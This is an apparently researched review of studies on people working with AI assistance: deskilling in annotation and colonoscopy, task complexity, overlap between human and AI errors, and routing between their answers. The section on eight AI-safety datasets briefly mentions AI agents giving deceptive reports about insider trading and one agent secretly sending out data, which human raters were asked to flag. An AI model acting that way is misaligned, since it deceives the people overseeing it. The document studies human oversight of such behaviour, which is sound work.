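A broader approach is to teach people about AI in general. Jain and colleagues cite *AI Knowledge* (2023), by Pinski, Adam and Benlian, to support the view that people and AI complement each other better when people learn the strengths and weaknesses of both. But bad advice can still mislead people who have had this education. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious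 errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

### Face annotators after the AI was gone

People also learn from the AI, including what counts as finished work. The second part of the face-annotation experiment by Xu and colleagues tested what remained of this learning after the suggestions stopped. For two to three weeks, one group had worked unaided, one with the AI that flagged few faces, and one with the AI that flagged many. All three groups then annotated 12 new videos by hand.

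Annotators who had worked with the AI that flagged few faces were now slower than both other groups, especially on videos with three or more faces. Most of this slowdown came from the less experienced annotators. Those who had used the AI that flagged many faces were as fast as people who had worked by hand throughout. They also had higher recall than the first group, and this difference came mainly from the more experienced annotators.

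This is surprising, because users of the AI that flagged few faces had more practice adding missing ones. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. That AI's face tracker was not designed for human review, which may have kept newer annotators from developing good working habits. Its users may also have come to accept videos with some missing faces and applied that standard to their own work. The other AI showed its users more of the faces they were supposed to find.

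The evidence for a loss of skill is weak, although the researchers call the result a negative training effect. The three groups had similar experience, but nobody measured their unaided performance on this task before they used the AI. The slower group might have been slower from the start, or might have improved less than the others without getting worse. Xu and colleagues report a significant difference in recall only between the two groups that had used AI, not between either of them and the group that never had.

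Averages may also hide a problem that affects only some people. In both groups that had used AI, the charts show more videos with unusually low recall after the AI was gone, mostly from less experienced annotators. Xu and colleagues suggest that the AI had led some people to work to a higher standard than their own, and that they went back to their own standard without it. They did not test this statistically.

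### Doctors' unaided detection after using AI

Doctors performing a colonoscopy have a similar job to annotators who search for events. They watch video from inside the bowel for small growths that are easy to miss, and an AI can mark suspicious places on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, drew wide attention because it suggested that doctors who had used the AI became worse at finding growths without it.

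The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment.

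The study did not randomly assign colonoscopies to the two periods, so patients may have differed between them. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that does not establish a lasting loss of skill, and the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution.

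A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
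|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI significantly helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's detection rate after they stopped using the AI differed significantly from its rate before they started. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Doctors with lower detection rates performed a smaller share of the colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

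The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because doctors who expect AI to point out polyps might search less actively on days without it, then recover once they stop using it altogether. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

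The trial was too small to rule out a decline like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to as low as about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This group was also still learning, and an average of well over a year passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

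Other studies suggest that doctors' skills do not decline when they use AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of data from Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who learned without it, but the study included only six doctors.

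### Why teams with the same tool might differ

Practice could explain why one annotator gains from a tool while another loses. In the fact-checking example, raters who start at 67% and 74% both finish near 70% if they follow the AI's verdicts to the same degree. Different starting scores account for different gains but not for different final scores, so they can't explain why scorers 2 and 8 in the sleep study, who both started far behind the AI, finished so far apart.

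Years in a profession are also a poor measure of relevant practice. In the study by Yu and colleagues, years of experience did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. A radiologist's career includes many kinds of work, while the fact-checkers had practised the narrow task that the researchers tested.

Everyone on a project usually gets the same instruction, as the sleep scorers did, but people can learn different things from it. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants saw examples of an AI's strengths and weaknesses and had to work out the pattern themselves. Only half described it correctly, and they then performed significantly better with the AI than the others. They may simply have been more attentive or better at the task. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that people with the same tool and instruction can perform differently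 because only some understand the tool's weaknesses.

Habits formed with the tool are less likely to explain the sleep scorers' results, since the scorers used it on only a few recordings. Habits could matter more on projects that last for weeks. In the Norwegian trial, five of the 13 doctors found polyps more often after using AI than before, six found them less often, and two stayed about the same. But with about 100 colonoscopies per phase, chance alone would often move a doctor's detection rate by six or seven percentage points, so these results do not show that AI affected the doctors' skills differently.

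## Task difficulty and the AI's own error rate

Kraft and colleagues suggested task complexity as one reason for the unequal gains in the sleep study. Complexity is hard to use as an explanation because it covers several things that can vary separately. The AI may often be wrong, people may find its answers hard to check, people and AI may fail on the same items, or the task may have no single right answer.

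Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 articles with experiments on people who make decisions with AI, and found that few had taken task complexity into account. They use Robert Wood's definition, in which complexity depends on how many pieces of information a task requires, how many steps it takes, and how much either changes during the task. The definition leaves out the AI's accuracy and the person's ability. The earlier experiments they summarise had mixed results. In two, people did worse with AI or caught fewer of its errors when each item had more features. In another, complexity did not affect performance, apparently because people learned as they worked.

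### Harder tasks with an equally accurate AI

If a harder task also makes the AI less accurate, researchers can't tell whether the difficulty or the AI's errors affected people. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by keeping the AI's accuracy constant. Their 258 participants each planned three trips. The researchers varied the number of constraints on the trips and how predictable the outcomes were, but in every condition the AI suggested the wrong route for exactly one of the three trips. Participants chose a route, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice.

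These averages come from *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance.

| | Low complexity | Medium | High | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 79% | 58% | 61% | 72% | 60% |
| Switched to the AI's route after disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% | 22% | 31% |
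| RAIR | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On more complex trips, people accepted more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. The AI was right 67% of the time throughout. People were more accurate than the AI on the simple trips and less accurate on the others. Their reported trust in the AI did not change with either kind of difficulty.

The experiment had no unaided group. Each person saw only one wrong suggestion, so a person's RSR could only be 0 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone whose first answer to that trip was also wrong. The averages give some information about groups of people but very little about individuals.

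In a second experiment, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, had 256 people plan similar trips in pairs, again with an AI that was right two times out of three. The experiment recorded the route each person first chose alone. The pair then discussed their choices and saw the AI's suggestion before they settled on a route.

| | Individuals at first | Pairs at the end | Pairs agreeing with the AI |
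|---|---|---|---|
| Four constraints | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight constraints | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Ranges and probabilities | 45% | 51% | 43% |

Accuracy rose by 7 points with eight constraints and by 3 with four, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of talking to a partner. The last two rows show more clearly how the value of the same AI depends on the person's own ability. Pairs with exact information would have lost 24 points by copying every suggestion, while pairs with only ranges and probabilities would have gained about 16. Yet the pairs with less information agreed with the AI less often.

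These results come from trip planning, not annotation, but they suggest a problem for annotation projects that offer AI help mainly on hard items. Annotators may need help most on those items and also be least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Opportunity and risk

An AI's error rate alone does not show how much people can add to it, because they may fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters, with at least three raters per item in each of three conditions. Unaided committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The two often erred on different items:

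| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The researchers define two quantities:

opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong)

risk = P(human wrong and AI right)

Here, the committee's answer would correct Sonnet's on 12.7% of items (the opportunity) and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5% (the risk).

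Suppose an ideal chooser always picks the right answer when either source has it. It would be right on 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0% of the items. That is 12.7 points better than Sonnet, because the chooser adds the items that only the committee got right. It is 15.5 points better than the committee, because it adds the items that only Sonnet got right. The more accurate source always has the smaller gap to the ideal, so

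largest possible gain over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

This limit applies to any method that selects one of two finished answers. If two sources fail on exactly the same items, the opportunity and the risk are both zero, and choosing between them gains nothing. If the committee's and Sonnet's mistakes had been independent, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7%. It was only 12.7% because some items were hard for both.

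A second AI would have been a less useful partner than the human committees. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, the other model tested, were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and models (0.41). On the test items, an ideal choice between the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for Gemini and people and 79.1% for Sonnet and people. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did.

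People helped most on judgements that need little specialist knowledge. In one dataset, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a task. Among tasks that named the objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. In another dataset, they judged whether an AI trading agent had reported honestly on its use of inside information. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that committees judged correctly, while committees wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet judged correctly.

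### Assistance on the eight datasets

Both forms of assistance changed overall accuracy only slightly. Committees that saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 61.7% of the time, and those that worked through subtasks partly filled in by Gemini were right 64.5% of the time. Results varied widely between datasets. The table covers the 3,163 test items, so its figures differ slightly from those for the full set.

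| Dataset and question | Unaided committee | With candidate answers | With subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench: which answers about a culture are true? | 71 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 67 |
| Attune: which chatbot reply did the user prefer? | 46 | 50 | 45 | 53 | 49 |
| SafeAgent: should a household robot do this? | 85 | 83 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| Liar's Bench: is the AI's last message deceptive? | 47 | 42 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
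| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 40 | 42 | 48 | 49 | 47 |
| FACTS: factual questions for web search | 80 | 53 | 77 | 81 | 89 |
| Diff-Aware: when does a difference between groups matter? | 38 | 69 | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| SHADE-Arena: did an AI agent act suspiciously? | 60 | 66 | 72 | 69 | 72 |

On Diff-Aware, which draws on laws and medical sources, both forms of assistance raised accuracy by over 30 points. Both models were far more accurate than unaided people on this dataset, so copying the models' answers would have produced a gain of about this size. But only 13 people supplied the unaided ratings for the dataset's 120 items, so a few inaccurate raters could have made the gain look larger than it was.

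The loss on FACTS was 26.3 points with candidate answers over the full set. Much of this loss probably occurred because the assistants that produced the suggestions could not search the web, whereas the models in the last two columns could do so on FACTS and CulturalBench. Raters therefore saw advice from Sonnet without web search, so the result does not show what effect help from a model that is right 81% of the time would have.

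Both forms of assistance made committees' mistakes more like the AI's. The table below compares each form with the model it used. The last two rows are calculated from the other rows and the models' accuracy.

| | Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | Subtasks, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
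| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Accuracy of an ideal choice between the two | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

The subtasks made committees two points more accurate, but they also cut five points from the best possible result of combining the committees' answers with Gemini's. Assisted raters would therefore suit a project that uses their labels directly, while a project that plans to combine human and AI labels might do better with unaided raters.

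In safety work, the type of mistake also matters, because letting a dangerous plan through usually does more harm than refusing a harmless one. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while it rose on safe plans.

Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They could not see the ranking, so it can't have influenced them. The short rationales may have influenced them, or raters may simply have found the same wrong answers plausible.

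CulturalBench shows that voting helps less when raters share errors. Individual raters were 60.2% accurate unaided, 66.9% with candidate answers and 68.9% with subtasks. Assistance hardly improved the committees' accuracy, because voting added 11 points to the accuracy of unaided raters but only 4 or 5 to that of assisted raters.

These results do not come from a randomised comparison. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that people were assigned to them at random. On the robot tasks, the unaided group had 11 people and the subtask group had 43. The figures for items where "the model was wrong" are also based on answers the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice raters saw. The overall pattern does match the results of Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checkers also became less accurate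 where an AI's verdicts were wrong.

Two data-handling errors also nearly changed the result. On FACTS, ratings left over from earlier work gave unaided committees about seven votes per question, while assisted committees had three, and the extra votes made unaided people look better. On CulturalBench, the software that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided ones because of their formatting, but almost none from the subtask group. This alone produced most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers corrected both errors before calculating their results.

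### Tasks without a single right answer

Attune looks very hard in the table, where no source scores above 53% at choosing between two replies. This may be because other people cannot work out the correct answer. The label records which reply the original user preferred, and neither the raters nor the models saw the earlier conversation.

In one example, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. Gemini's subtasks were to check whether the user's message mentioned a film and whether the reply contained an irrelevant reference, and Gemini answered "no" and "yes". All three raters who saw these answers chose the other reply. Their choice was wrong by the answer key but reasonable, since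 the question about a film makes no sense without the earlier conversation.

Some other labels are doubtful for different reasons. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, an AI agent secretly sent out data, but the item was apparently labelled by whether the attempt had succeeded, so raters who followed the model's "suspicious" verdict lost a point for a reasonable judgement. Errors in the answer key can therefore look like over-reliance on the model. On subjective items, raters will never all match one user's preference, however much help they have.

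### Choosing between finished answers

Reaching the ideal 78% requires knowing which source is right on each item. In practice, a program called a router estimates this, usually from each source's confidence.

Shi and colleagues tried four measures of the model's confidence, including its stated confidence and how often five repeated answers agreed. They combined these with three rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's: use the more confident of the two, use the human's when the AI's confidence is below a threshold, or use the one estimated more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone. Even that figure overstates how well the rules work, because the best rule was picked after seeing the test scores.

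The comparison was also demanding, because a project would not know in advance whether people or the AI would do better on each dataset. Across all test items, a router that chose between Sonnet's five answers and the three raters' answers, depending on which set agreed more, was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This 0.9-point gain is statistically significant but tiny compared with the 12.1-point gain from an ideal choice, which would have been right 79.1% of the time.

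Confidence predicted correctness too weakly for routing to do much better. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. For agreement among the human raters, the figure is 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Adjusting the confidence figures to match actual accuracy more closely did not necessarily help, because a router has to separate wrong answers from right ones, and confidence can match accuracy on average without doing that.

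The worst failures came when the AI was confidently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, which stopped the router based on repeated answers from using 39 correct human refusals. Shi and colleagues also tested a second method, in which a language model decided from the question alone whether to ask a person or the AI, following written rules about what people are good at. On the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, about 59% of the corrections people could have made were missed by both methods, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five datasets.

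The written rules came from an earlier study of other tasks and did not transfer well. On CulturalBench, they made the result 6.9 points worse than the AI alone. The researchers later noticed a pattern that would have worked better. Each question has four possible answers to mark as true or false, and nearly always exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked several as true, only the committee was right on 96 questions and only Sonnet on 23. Using the committee's answer in these cases would have added 73 correct answers, about 6 points. But this rule depends on a quirk of the dataset, and telling Sonnet to choose a single answer might work just as well.

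Assistance did not improve routing. Raters who had worked through the subtasks were more confident, so the router used their answers more often, and its accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unaided raters (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.6).

Combining human and AI answers did work in a study of predictions about brain research. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used data from 171 neuroscience experts. Each expert saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, chose the one they thought was real, and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 judged the same 100 pairs.

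The method turns each judgement into a number. Its size is the confidence, and its sign is positive for the first abstract and negative for the second. A logistic regression then learns how much weight each source deserves:

P(first abstract is real) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b₀ + b₁ × human score + b₂ × AI score

Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.01 and b₂ is 0.6. An expert picks the second abstract with a confidence of 80, which contributes −0.8, and the model picks the first with a score of 2, which contributes +1.2. The sum is 0.4, which gives the first abstract a 60% probability of being real, so the combined answer matches the model's. If the model's score had been 1, the sum would have been −0.2 and the combined answer would have matched the expert's.

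The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues say this happened because models and experts were both right more often when they were more confident, and because they found different items difficult. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the seven teams were separate results, although they share the same experts and abstracts.

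A likely reason this worked when most of the routers failed is that Yáñez and colleagues had only one kind of task. They fitted the weights on 99 pairs of abstracts and tested them on the hundredth, whereas most of the routers had to apply one rule to very different datasets, including two that had supplied no training examples. Yáñez and colleagues had also chosen test items and models for which the gap between AI and experts was small. The mathematics probably does not explain the difference, because with one person, one model and two options, weighting the answers nearly always amounts to picking one of them, and Shi and colleagues also tried a form of logistic regression. An annotation project that labels the same kind of item for months is closer to the Yáñez study, provided it has enough items with known answers to fit the weights.

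### Subtasks of unequal difficulty

One annotation job can contain both easy and hard judgements. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, studied search engine panels that respond to an ambiguous query with a question and several options to click. Crowdworkers had already scored 1,034 panels from 1 to 5 on preference, overall quality, query coverage, option diversity and option order. Four language models then scored the same panels.

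The system accepted the models' combined label if their average stated confidence was high and their confidence figures were close together. Otherwise, it sent the item to human review. The researchers chose the thresholds for each subtask using a tenth of the data. The kappa values below are weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The last column is calculated from the published counts of matching and mismatching labels.

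| Subtask | Kappa, best model alone | Kappa, whole system | Labels that skipped review | Of those, share that differed from the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.33 | 0.76 | 45% | about 51% |
| Quality | 0.26 | 0.78 | 26% | about 53% |
| Coverage | 0.38 | 0.84 | 26% | about 71% |
| Diversity | 0.31 | 0.85 | 24% | about 68% |
| Option order | 0.16 | 0.79 | 30% | about 60% |

Tavakoli and Zamani conclude that a project could cut human work by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality. But nobody reviewed the flagged items. The system gave them the existing crowd labels, which were also used to score the results, so every flagged item counted as correct. The large rise in kappa is partly a result of this scoring method.

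Every mismatch must therefore be among the labels that skipped review, and more than half of those labels differed from the crowd's. Most were close, with an average error of 0.7 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale, and some mismatches may be the crowd's mistakes. Still, the models' confidence did not identify labels that people would have given.

The share of labels that skipped review also did not reflect how hard the subtasks were for the models. The models did worst on the order of the options, where 30% of the labels skipped review, and best on coverage, where only 26% did. Before letting any labels skip review, a project team should check a sample of the accepted ones against new human labels, separately for each subtask.

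### When the AI is better than the annotators

People and AI scored similarly in the eight-dataset study partly because of how Shi and colleagues selected the datasets. They required a screening model to score below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. They considered more than forty candidates, and the most common reason for rejection was that AI already did too well. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, the model scored 95.8%. Sonnet's 65.3% is therefore its score on tasks where AI still struggled, and is weak evidence of how it would do on oversight work in general. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also available by the time the study appeared.

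The opportunity shrinks as the AI improves, since it equals the AI's error rate multiplied by people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. If that accuracy stayed at the levels seen with Sonnet, people would have to check many more items to find each mistake they could correct:

| AI accuracy | Opportunity, unaided people | Items per correction | Opportunity, with candidate answers | Items per correction |
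|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 8 | 7.1% | 14 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 27 | 2.1% | 49 |
| 95% | 1.8% | 54 | 1.0% | 97 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 272 | 0.2% | 485 |

The real figures could be better or worse, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be ones that people also find hard, or odd ones that anyone would notice. Yáñez and colleagues accept that adding a person may help less as models improve, and would not help at all if the model were never wrong.

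The case for showing annotators AI suggestions on every item is weaker when the AI is much stronger than they are. A project that only wants accurate labels would then do better to use the AI's labels directly, and people are more useful for finding out where the AI fails. Sending them only the items on which the AI has low confidence isn't enough, because they would never see its confident errors. A random sample labelled without AI assistance would include some of those errors.

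Better assistance could also make the AI's mistakes easier to see. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI could give people evidence, tests or subtasks they can verify, to help them judge answers they could not have produced themselves. Their own subtasks did not do this on CulturalBench, where Gemini had already filled in nearly all the answers. Their experiments also can't show what would happen with systems that outperform people at everything.

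Tasks that ask for people's own views are an exception. If a developer wants to know which of two replies users prefer, the users' answer is correct by definition, and a model can only predict it. Accurate predictions could replace some of the ratings, but the developer would still need to check them against new ratings from people who had not seen the model's answer first.
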